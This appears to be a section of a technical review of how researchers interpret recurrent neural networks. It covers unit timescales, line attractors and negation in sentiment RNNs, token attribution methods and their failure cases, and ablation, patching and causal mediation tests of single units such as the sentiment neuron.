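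A lasting trace does not show that the network uses it. Dominey ran the same kind of test on a recurrent network whose internal connections were random and never trained. Different groups of units still converged at different rates, so slow convergence can occur without learning. But training seems to matter in language models. In a GRU that Chien and colleagues trained, long timescales were more common after 30 passes through the data than after about ten.

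### Connections and ablation

Chien and colleagues investigated what the slow units do by examining the weights from each unit to the input and forget gates of the others. Units with longer timescales tended to have a larger number of unusually strong weights, but the correlation was 0.31, so timescale accounts for only about 10% of the variation in that number.

Chien and colleagues then picked out two small groups of units. Nine "controller" units, mostly with medium or long timescales, had many strong connections to one another. Ten "integrator" units had long timescales, but their outgoing weights were close to the average pattern. The researchers ablated each group and measured the change in the probability that the network gave to the correct next word. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen units.

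| Units ablated | Loss on all words, compared with random units | Loss on the last word of each sentence, compared with random units |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Larger ($d = -4.85$) | Smaller ($d = 0.67$) |
| Integrators | Smaller ($d = 2.50$) | Slightly larger ($d = -0.34$) |

The integrator results fit the idea that these units help most when the network has more of the sentence to draw on. But the effect on last words is small, and it's unclear why ablating the controllers does less harm there than ablating random units. The statistic $d$ is the difference in means divided by the spread across batches of 1,000 tokens. Averaging over so many tokens makes the spread small, so even a $d$ of −4.85 may correspond to a modest change in probability. Ablation also removes everything these units contribute, including their responses to recent words, so it can't show that the trace of earlier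 text was what mattered.

The connectivity results did not replicate in two other networks. A GRU and a smaller LSTM, with 100 units per layer, also had few units with long timescales, but the correlation between timescale and strong connections was −0.10 in the GRU and −0.05 in the smaller LSTM. Chien and colleagues caution that they had not tuned the GRU's training and that its weights are hard to compare with an LSTM's. For now, the finding that slow units are rare has better support than the claim that they control the rest of the network.

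### Evidence that accumulates along a line

Some networks need to retain information for a whole document. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They searched for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the network receives an input of zeros. In each network they found about 500, lying close to a single curve.

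They call this curve a line attractor. States near the line move towards it, and states on the line barely move. Positive words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, negative words push it towards the other, and neutral words have little effect. The network's output depends on the state's position along the line, which therefore works as a running total of the evidence.

Suppose a small displacement from a fixed point shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ with each token. Its time constant, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its original size, is

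$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

A displacement multiplied by 0.999 at each token decays with a time constant of about 1,000 tokens. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found roughly this time constant for the slowest direction in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words. After 175 tokens, about 84% of a displacement in that direction would remain. The next two directions had time constants of about 100 tokens, so about 17% would remain.

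*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) later extended the idea to more than two categories. It reports, for example, that the line becomes a triangle when there are three unordered categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still describes recurrent text classifiers this way.

In the simplest version of this account, each word adds the same amount to the total whatever comes before it, so the effect of "not bad" is the amount for "not" plus the amount for "bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged that this ignores word order and doesn't explain negation. On Yelp, the gated networks were about two percentage points more accurate than a bag-of-words model, which adds up a score for each word regardless of order, so the networks were probably doing more than adding up word scores.

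### How "not" changes the words after it

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the mechanism by which earlier words change a network's response to later ones. Shuffling the words in the test reviews lowered accuracy by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

The first network was trained to keep a running total of word values in an artificial language. Each ordinary word was worth between −2 and 2 points, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. The trained network had a line attractor, and both modifiers pushed its state off the line. The state stayed off for one word after "extremely" and four after "not", the same number of words that each modifier affected.

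Being off the line matters because a recurrent network's response to an input depends on its current state. After "not", the gates and other units have different values, so "good" can push the total down instead of up. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured this with the input Jacobian, a table of how strongly each unit would respond to a small change in each input. For a modifier $m$ and a later word $x$, they calculated

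$$w^\top\big(J_{h_m} - J_{h^*}\big)\,x$$

where $J_{h_m}$ is the Jacobian just after the modifier, $J_{h^*}$ is the Jacobian at a point on the line, and $w$ holds the weights that turn the state into a sentiment score. The result estimates how much the modifier changes the later word's immediate effect on the score.

Researchers measured how an earlier word changed the effects of 100 positive and 100 negative words in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. "The" changed them very little. "Extremely" strengthened both kinds, while "not" made positive words more negative and negative words more positive. The researchers also ranked the 10,000 most common words by how much each one changed the Jacobian. High-scoring words included "never", "definitely" and "zero", the last of which makes sense in reviews that mention "zero stars".

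Two directions in the state accounted for 96.2% of the variation among the states that modifiers produced. The average time constants along them were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. At those rates, about 2% and 10% of the displacement would remain after ten tokens, so the effect of "not" fades much sooner than the total it alters.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo support this explanation with an intervention on the state. At every step, they removed the part of it along the main modifier directions. Accuracy fell to about the level they had seen with shuffled reviews, and the network no longer handled "not awesome" correctly, though it still added up the sentiment of individual words. Removing the same number of random directions had a negligible effect.

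How much this mechanism contributes depends on the data. On Yelp, a plain bag-of-words model scored 93.57% and the GRU scored 95.84%. Adding fading modifier effects, including extra weight for the beginning and end of a review, raised the bag-of-words score to 95.63%, which closed about 90% of the gap. On IMDB film reviews, the GRU beat the plain model by only 0.16 points, so negation could account for little of its performance. The Jacobian also only approximates a word's effect, because it is based on small changes and a real word is a full-sized input. Swapping words and running the network measures the effect directly.

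Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that the GRU's starting state acts much like the word "extremely", strengthening the effect of words at the beginning of a review. Words near the end also count for more, because part of their effect takes around 50 tokens to fade. Every word in a short test sentence is near both the beginning and the end, so its measured effect may be larger than it would be in the middle of a document. Adding neutral text before and after the sentence would show how much larger.

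### Separating a word's own effect from an interaction

The same question about "not" applies to a single unit. A researcher can answer it with four sentences, such as "The food is now good" and "The food is not good", and the same pair with "bad", where "now" is the length-matched control. These are invented activations, measured just after the last word:

| | "good" | "bad" | "good" minus "bad" |
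|---|---|---|---|
| "now" | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| "not" | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| "not" minus "now" | −0.9 | 0.7 | |

"Not" lowers the activation by 0.9 before "good" and raises it by 0.7 before "bad". Its average effect across the two adjectives is −0.1. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, −0.9 − 0.7 = −1.6. If each word simply added a fixed amount, "not" would have the same effect before both adjectives and the interaction would be zero.

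An interaction can also arise because a unit's activation nears the limit of its range. If "good" alone brings the activation to 0.98, "extremely" can hardly raise it further, even if the two words contribute separately to the unit's input. This limit would shrink the effect of "extremely" but could not reverse its sign. The reversal in the table is therefore stronger evidence that "not" changes the unit's response to the adjective. The unit might still have learned only a few common phrases, so the researcher should repeat the test with less familiar combinations, such as "not soggy", and with other words between "not" and the adjective.

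An average over ordinary text can hide these effects completely, because it depends on how often each phrase occurs. If "good" follows "not" 75% of the time and "bad" follows it the other 25%, the average effect of "not" is −0.5. For the same unit, if "good" follows "not" about 44% of the time and "bad" follows it otherwise, the average is zero, although "not" changes the activation substantially in every sentence.

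The expected response of Ming and colleagues could also miss the effect because it measures the change when "not" arrives, and this unit may not change until the adjective arrives. Averaging absolute differences, as Chien and colleagues did, would prevent the cancellation but hide the reversal of sign. The researcher should instead report the effect of "not" separately for each adjective.

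## Crediting tokens by gradients and decomposition

Trying every substitution is feasible for a 100-character passage, but a document of 8,192 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 410 million single-token substitutions. Attribution methods estimate every token's contribution from one run or a few dozen. Researchers mostly use these methods to explain a network's output, such as a sentiment score, but they can also apply them to the activation of one hidden unit at one position.

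### Gradients and occlusion

A network reads each token as a vector $x_s$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_s} a_{j,t}$ lists how fast the activation of unit $j$ at position $t$ would change with each number in that vector. If the rate stayed constant all the way from the original token to its replacement $v$, the token effect would be

$$a_{j,t}(x) - a_{j,t}(x^{s \to v}) \approx (x_s - x_v)\cdot\nabla_{x_s} a_{j,t}$$

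*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes the same approximation for patching transformer components. Gradient times input is the special case in which the replacement is a vector of zeros, so the score is $x_s\cdot\nabla_{x_s} a_{j,t}$.

One backward pass gives the gradient for every token, but only for one unit at one position, whereas a substitution run gives the effect of one edit on every unit at every later position. Gradients therefore save the most work when there are many tokens and few units.

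Occlusion replaces the token's vector with zeros, runs the network again and measures the change in the unit's activation. It needs one extra run per token and doesn't assume that the activation changes at a constant rate as the vector changes. However, in most networks no token has a vector of zeros, so the result may differ from the effect of substituting any real token.

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

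$$R_s = (x_s - x'_s)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_s} a_{j,t}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $a_{j,t}(x) - a_{j,t}(x')$, a property called completeness. The paper suggests zero vectors as the baseline for text. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. A hidden unit may well be active on a string of zero vectors, so the researcher should check this before reading the scores as shares of the activation.

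Choosing a baseline can take some work. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) settled on sequences of full stops only after extended experimentation and advice from the method's creators. Even then, numerical problems made the scores unusable for about 6% of their Yelp samples.

### Relevance propagation through gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the activation to be explained and divides it among the inputs that produced it, then divides each share again until it reaches the tokens. If unit $k$ receives the sum $z_k = \sum_i w_{ki}a_i + b_k$ and has relevance $R_k$, input $i$ gets

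$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{w_{ki}\,a_i}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the part that goes to $\varepsilon$ and the biases $b_k$, the scores add up to the original activation.

An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals, which the rule above doesn't cover. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule for these products. As *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes it, the rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Applied to a cell, the method splits $c_t$ into $f_t c_{t-1}$ and $i_t g_t$. Repeating this split back through time gives each candidate value $g_s$ a relevance equal to its term in the unrolled cell equation. The method then divides that relevance between the token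 at $s$ and the previous hidden state, whose share is passed back to earlier tokens.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) defends this rule by arguing that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. It also lists alternatives, such as dividing the relevance equally between gate and signal. The choice of rule matters for tokens that enable a response. If the first "[" affects the link unit only by opening its input gate for the second, the rule the paper defends gives the first bracket no credit, even though replacing that bracket would keep the unit low.

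*Language Production Dynamics with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Calvillo and Crocker, 2018) used a related method to trace words through the hidden units of a simple recurrent network. The network had 120 hidden units and produced sentences from a 43-word vocabulary. The method combined the weights from each previous word to the hidden units with scores for how those units affected the next word. The word "a" promoted the names of toys through the hidden units, and "the" promoted locations. The network had no gates and all its activations were positive, which made the scores easier to interpret than in an LSTM.

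### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues devised contextual decomposition specifically for LSTMs. The researcher chooses a word or phrase, and the method splits the hidden state into $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$. The part that comes from the phrase alone is $\beta_t$, and $\gamma_t$ is everything else. Both start at zero, and each token updates them as follows:

1. Split the input and forget gates and the candidate value into contributions from the current token, $\beta_{t-1}$, $\gamma_{t-1}$ and the bias.
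2. Multiply out $f_t c_{t-1}$ and $i_t g_t$. Products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go into the phrase's part of the cell. All the others go into the remainder, including interactions between the phrase and other words.
3. Split $\tanh(c_t)$ between the two parts of the cell and multiply each by the whole output gate.

Because $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$ is not the sum of $\tanh(y_1)$ and $\tanh(y_2)$, the method averages over the orders in which the terms could be added. With two terms, the first gets

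$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

$\beta_t$ has one entry per unit, so entry $j$ is already the phrase's score for unit $j$. The split assumes that this averaging divides the gates sensibly and that interactions belong to the remainder. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies both the nonlinearities and the division of credit for interactions as sources of approximation error.

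In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive, while the four other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues treat this as a failure of the other methods, but replacing "favorite" with a neutral word might well make the phrase less negative, so a negative score could be correct as a measure of the token's effect. The effect of replacing the word includes its interactions with the rest of the text, while contextual decomposition estimates what the word contributes apart from them.

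### Why a decisive token can have almost no gradient

Suppose the activation of a unit in a network without gates is $\sigma(20(u_1 + u_2 - 1.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each $u$ is 1 if a certain token is present and 0 if it is absent. The activation is close to 1 only when both tokens are present. Changing 1.5 to 0.5 makes either token sufficient. With both tokens present, each gets these scores:

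| Method | Both tokens needed | Either token sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.0009 | 0.0000 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relevance propagation | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Averaging over orders, bias first | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the first case, removing either token turns the unit off, but gradient times input is almost zero. The slope of a sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is tiny when $\sigma$ is near 0 or 1. A small change to the input then has almost no effect, even if changing a whole token would move the sum across the threshold.

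Saturation also shrinks gradients at an LSTM's gates. When an input gate is at 0.999, its slope is about 0.001, so a token that opened the gate gets almost no credit through it. The token that supplied the candidate value can still have a large gradient if the candidate isn't also near its limit.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem here because its path crosses the threshold. But most of the rise happens over about a tenth of the path, so calculating the gradient at only a few points could miss it. With a hard threshold, like the one in the two-unit bracket network, the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients also gives zero.

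The table also shows a limit of scores that add up to the response. Integrated gradients gives each token 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a token that is necessary for the response from one that isn't. Occlusion can, but in the second case it gives zero to both tokens, which together cause the whole response. Relevance propagation gives each token 2.00 in the first case because the bias gets −3.00.

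### LSTMs built by hand

With a trained network, it is hard to know whether a strange score reflects the network or the attribution method. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand. Each solved one of three tasks perfectly:

- **Counting:** decide whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s. A single cell goes up by a fixed amount at each "a" and down by the same amount at each "b".
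- **Subsequences:** decide whether a string of "a", "b", "c" and "d" contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with or without other letters in between. One network uses seven counters. The other simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, and its forget gates clear the cells at every step.
- **Brackets:** predict the next valid closing bracket. The network keeps a stack of the brackets still open.

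The counting network's score for "more 'a's" is its one hidden activation, so crediting tokens for the score also credits them for the unit's activation. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients all gave "a" a positive score and "b" a negative one, as expected. Saliency, which sums the gradient's entries without multiplying by the input, gave every token zero because the entries for "a" and "b" cancel.

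Relevance propagation assigned zero relevance to every opening stretch with equal numbers of "a"s and "b"s. The cell returns to zero after such a stretch, so no relevance is left to divide among its letters, even though each letter changed the cell's value. Hao tested this explanation by making the gates less saturated, which kept the cell slightly away from zero. With the most saturated gates tested, 99.8% of test strings had these zero-relevance stretches, compared with 22.0% in a less saturated network that still had 100.0% accuracy. The $\varepsilon$ added to the denominator when dividing relevance probably contributes too. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and a cell value of 0.0000033, the average in the most saturated network, the rule passes back only about 0.3% of what exact division would.

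The two subsequence networks classify every string identically, but the attribution methods produced very different scores for them. In the counter network, every method except saliency generally gave credit only to letters that formed one of the subsequences, although relevance propagation missed the first letter of each. In the automaton network, saliency, gradient times input and relevance propagation gave credit only to the last letter when explaining the predicted class, and the integrated gradients scores had no obvious pattern.

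Occlusion failed on the automaton network for a different reason. Replacing a letter with a vector of zeros resets that network to its starting state, so the letter's score depends on whether the letters after it would produce the same answer on their own. In "acb", occluding "c" leaves only "b" after the reset, and the answer changes from true to false. Replacing "c" with any other letter would not change the answer, because "a" would still come before "b".

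Hao also removed the highest-scoring letter from each of 100 strings, recalculated the scores and repeated this until the string no longer contained any of the subsequences. These are the average percentages of each string removed, so lower is better:

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
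| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |

Random removal took 96.1% of the string and the best possible order took 42.7%. Integrated gradients was therefore close to the best possible order on one network and close to random removal on the other.

In the bracket network, saturation made all three gradient methods give zero everywhere. Small differences in saturation also affected integrated gradients, which were visibly different across three versions of the counter network whose counting steps differed by less than 0.001.

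Hao concludes that readers should treat attribution heatmaps with scepticism, partly because nobody knows in advance whether a trained network resembles the counter or the automaton. The hand-built gates are extremely saturated, so the attribution methods may fail less often on trained networks. Whether some results count as failures depends on what the scores are meant to measure. In "aacb", Hao expected both "a"s to get credit, but occlusion gave them zero in the counter network, which is correct if the score measures the effect of removing one "a".

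### Following grammatical number through the gates

The gradient of an output with respect to a token is a sum over all the paths through the network that connect them. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) uses this to find out how a subject's grammatical number reaches the verb. It studies the same two-layer LSTM as Chien and colleagues, and measures the output as the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, such as "run" minus "runs" after "boys".

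As the baseline, they used the midpoint between the vectors for the singular and plural forms of the subject. This isolates number better than a vector of zeros, which would also remove the noun's meaning. They then applied integrated gradients and divided the result among the paths. In every type of sentence, the same path carried the most positive attribution. It runs through the first layer's candidate value, cell and hidden state to the second layer's candidate value, then enters the second layer's cell and stays there until the verb.

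| Sentence type | Number of paths | Share of positive attribution, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb directly after subject | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase between them | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb between them | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

A 3% share is large among 41,561 paths, since an equal division would give each about 0.002%. Within the second layer's cell, units 125 and 337 consistently received the most attribution. Researchers had previously identified the same two units by ablation. When another noun came between the subject and verb, information about its grammatical number followed a similar path. The noun's attribution was typically negative if its number differed from the subject's.

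Lu and colleagues checked the subject's main path by intervening on the network. For sentences with a prepositional phrase, accuracy was 87% in the full network. It fell to 51%, about chance, when they held this path at average values. When they kept the path and held the others at average values, accuracy was 70%. A path with only 5% to 10% of the positive attribution was necessary for good performance, so its share of the attribution was a poor guide to how much accuracy depended on it. Other paths mattered too, since accuracy was lower with the main path alone than in the full network.

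The number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between subject and verb, and Lu and colleagues speculate that the main path's share would keep falling in longer sentences.

### Recent tests on state-space models

Mamba, a recurrent language model design from 2023, updates its state by $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current input and act much like gates. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) rewrites Mamba, RWKV and similar models as a form of attention, so that attribution methods for transformers also apply to them.

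Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, showed why gradient times input works badly on Mamba models. If an output is the product of two signals that both grow in proportion to the input, the method counts it twice. For the recurrent part, they treat $A_t$, $B_t$ and the matrix that reads out the state as constants. Like the usual rule for LSTMs, this gives a token no credit for controlling what the state keeps.

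The MambaLRP paper tested token scores by altering tokens from lowest to highest score and from highest to lowest, then comparing how the output changed. A random order gets a result of about zero on this test. On film reviews, gradient times input got 0.078, −0.106 and −0.043 for models of 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, while MambaLRP got 1.248 and 1.157 on the two larger models. Treating the recurrent matrices as constants mattered most. Without this step, a result of 1.978 on film reviews fell to 0.577.

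A test with known source tokens gave a very different ranking. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained small Mamba models to copy a string of 50 tokens, then checked whether each method gave high scores to the tokens being copied. On a measure where chance is 0.5, MambaLRP scored 0.40 and the other methods scored between 0.83 and 0.88. But the test assumed that the model used the expected source position for each token, and Pitorro and Treviso did not confirm this by swapping tokens. On translation, MambaLRP scored higher than their own method for combining layers, but lower than their best single-layer results.

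More recent work studies images instead of text, or networks that are not recurrent. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) reports better results than MambaLRP on two image models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) studies features that a second network extracts from a language model's activations. The attribution methods agreed well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with measured causal effects. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right. None of these studies tests attributions to single recurrent units.

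### Choosing between a score and a swap

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only in relation to a stated set of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a chosen tolerance, and the altered inputs must be valid for the model. For a recurrent unit, the researcher could, for example, replace each letter in a sample of tokens with another letter and measure how the unit's activation changes. The sample should include tokens with low scores, because any influential tokens the method missed would be among them.

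If the estimates are close to the measured effects, researchers can use them instead of swaps on similar texts, for the same unit and the same kind of replacement. Even less accurate estimates are useful for choosing which tokens to swap. For 200 passages of 100 characters and an 87-character vocabulary, testing every single-character substitution takes 1.72 million runs. Testing only the five highest-scoring characters and five others in each passage, with ten replacements apiece, takes 20,000.

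Researchers need to swap a token before claiming that it triggers a unit, or that it has no effect because its score is near zero. The swap is especially important when gates are close to 0 or 1, or when one token may enable another's effect.

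## Removing or overwriting the unit

To test whether a unit affects the network's predictions, a researcher keeps the text the same and changes the unit while the network runs. There are three common ways to do this:

- Ablation, which holds the unit at a constant, tests whether the output depends on the unit's normal activity.
- Overwriting, which sets the unit to a value that should produce a particular result, tests whether the unit can push the output in that direction.
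- Patching, which gives the unit its value from another text, tests whether the difference between the two values matters to the output.

Patching has several other names, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose two units both turn on inside links, and either is enough to make the network predict "]". Ablating one inside a link doesn't change that prediction, because the other is still on. But overwriting one with a high value in plain prose, where both are normally off, would make the network predict "]".

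In an LSTM, the result also depends on whether the researcher changes the cell state or the hidden state, and for how long. Setting a unit's hidden state to zero for one step hides the unit from the rest of the network, but the cell keeps its contents, so the hidden value can return at the next character. Setting the cell state to zero erases the unit's memory, and the unit stays off until the network writes to the cell again. A brief change to the hidden state could therefore have no effect on the network's predictions of a link's closing brackets, even if those predictions rely on the unit.

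### Connecting the token to the output

To test whether a token affects the output through a unit, the researcher has to change the token and control the unit in the same run. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this approach to study gender bias in the transformer GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is about 92.6. They also measure a direct and an indirect effect for each neuron. The direct effect is the change in the ratio when "man" replaces "nurse" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron is set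 to its "man" value.

Another way to measure the neuron's role is to change the word, restore the neuron's old value, and see how much of the change in the output disappears. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) defines the indirect effect this way. The two definitions can give very different answers. These are invented scores for "]" as the next character, for a link unit whose activation is 0.9 after the second bracket and 0.1 if a space replaces that bracket:

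| | Unit at 0.9 | Unit at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second "[" present | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Space in its place | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Replacing the bracket lowers the score from 4.0 to 0.0. If the researcher replaces the bracket but holds the unit at 0.9, the score is 0.5, so holding the unit prevents only an eighth of the drop. But leaving the bracket in place and lowering the unit to 0.1 reduces the score by 3.0, three quarters of the drop from replacing the bracket.

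Both figures are correct, because the unit has a large effect on the score only when the rest of the state also reflects the bracket. Reporting both figures shows this interaction. Vig and colleagues found that the total effect in GPT-2 was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the model is not linear. In the invented example, the direct and indirect effects are 3.5 and 3.0, which add up to 6.5, far more than the total effect of 4.0.

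The researcher should restore the unit's original value at every position from the changed token onwards. Otherwise the other units, which have also changed, will change it again at the next step. The edit should be a substitution, since an insertion or deletion would shift the later tokens so that the original values no longer match their positions.

Recurrent networks also allow an exact check on the code. Earlier tokens can affect later predictions only through the state. If the researcher patches in the whole state from another run, including every cell value, just after the last token that differs between the runs, all later outputs must match those of the other run. In the terms of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the state completely mediates the effect of the change. In a transformer, later positions can also draw on other earlier positions, so patching one position need not reproduce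 the full effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measures the effects of switching the input and of patching the whole state in a small transformer. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) includes an even simpler check that reinserting an activation's original value leaves the prediction unchanged.

Some papers define "indirect effect" differently. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), it is the part of a unit's effect on the output that passes through later units. A unit connected directly to the output layer could have a small indirect effect in this sense and still carry most of a token's influence.

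### The sentiment unit

The best-known example of overwriting a recurrent unit comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They spent about a month training a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a review was positive or negative from the network's final cell state, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post about the work, says the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to one that was highly predictive of sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

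The small difference shows that the other units add little when the classifier already has this one, but they may contain much of the same information. The difference is therefore not enough to conclude, as Radford and colleagues did, that this unit represented almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

To test whether the unit affects the output, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. The samples generated with the unit at 1 included "Best hammock ever!", while those generated at −1 included complaints about broken products and wasted money. The results were not entirely consistent, since one of the negative samples begins "Great little item".

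These samples are good evidence that the unit can influence what the network writes. But Radford and colleagues report neither a success rate nor a comparison with fixing other units. The generated text also feeds back into the network, so a positive word that the unit made more likely can affect later predictions through other units. Measuring the probabilities of positive and negative continuations on a fixed text would remove this feedback.

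Overwriting also doesn't show which tokens normally change the unit's value. OpenAI coloured reviews by the unit's value and noticed big shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. Perhaps the end of the sentence triggers the larger change and "lost" enables it. Replacing "lost" with "shot", and separately replacing the full stop with a comma, would test this.

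### What removing the sentiment unit showed

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, examined the same network. They trained classifiers on all its units, on every unit except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The four datasets were the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR), Amazon customer reviews (CR) and IMDB. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

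| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points and raised it slightly on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and the accuracy of the sentiment unit alone was in the lower tail of their results. These classifiers had 100 inputs rather than one, but the results are still clear evidence that much of the information about sentiment is also available elsewhere in the state.

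Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit's value from the classifier's input and retrained the classifier, but they left the unit intact in the network, so their results don't show that the network can do without it. The unit's hidden value feeds into all the other units at each step, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from it. Holding the unit at a constant value throughout the run, then retraining the classifier on the other units, would show how much sentiment information they contain when they receive none from this unit.

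In another experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. Accuracy on SST fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one "Wonderful" barely changed accuracy, but adding ten reduced it to 50.30%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole review, instead of the final state, was hardly affected on SST.

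This experiment changes the input, but the outcome it measures is the decision of a classifier that uses all 4,096 units. It shows that the final state depends heavily on the last word, but it doesn't show whether the sentiment unit does. To test the unit, a researcher could record its activation after "Wonderful" and after a neutral word of the same length, such as "Cardboard".

Testing the whole chain from token to output would require the same four combinations as the link example. A researcher could change "love" to "hate" early in a review, run each version with the sentiment unit set to its "love" values and then to its "hate" values, and measure the probability of a later positive phrase each time. Neither paper reports such a test, so it is unknown how much of a word's effect on the network's predictions passes through the sentiment unit.

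The unit seems to be more than an accident of one training run. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version of the network, it also developed a strongly predictive sentiment unit, though with positive and negative reversed. They note that Nvidia's reproduction had the same reversal.

### Units that store, count and start an output

Moving a unit's values from one time step to another can test a more specific claim than ablation can. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) moved values this way in a pair of GRU networks in *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*. One network read a line of text, followed by a word and a number. The other wrote a new line with that word at the position given by the number. The networks put the word in the right place about 98% of the time.

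Lee and colleagues used classifiers to find groups of units that might store the word, count down to its position or start the output. They kept those with high integrated gradients scores for producing the word, then tested them by changing their values. Each group contained roughly 15% to 25% of the units. These are the results for a dataset of lines from books:

| Units changed | New values | Outcome measured | Rate |
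|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Zero, one step before the word was due | Word still in the right place | 20.0% |
| Storing | Their own values from the previous step | Word still in the right place | 83.3% |
| Counting | Their own values from one, two or three steps earlier | Word delayed by the same number of steps | 98.9% to 99.5% |
| Triggering | Their own values from just before the word was due, moved earlier | Word produced early | 90.4% to 94.2% |

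The result for the counting units is particularly convincing because general damage to the state would not delay a word by exactly three steps. The values written into those units were also ones they had held moments before. Zeroing a fifth of the state is weaker evidence, since it might spoil the output for many reasons.

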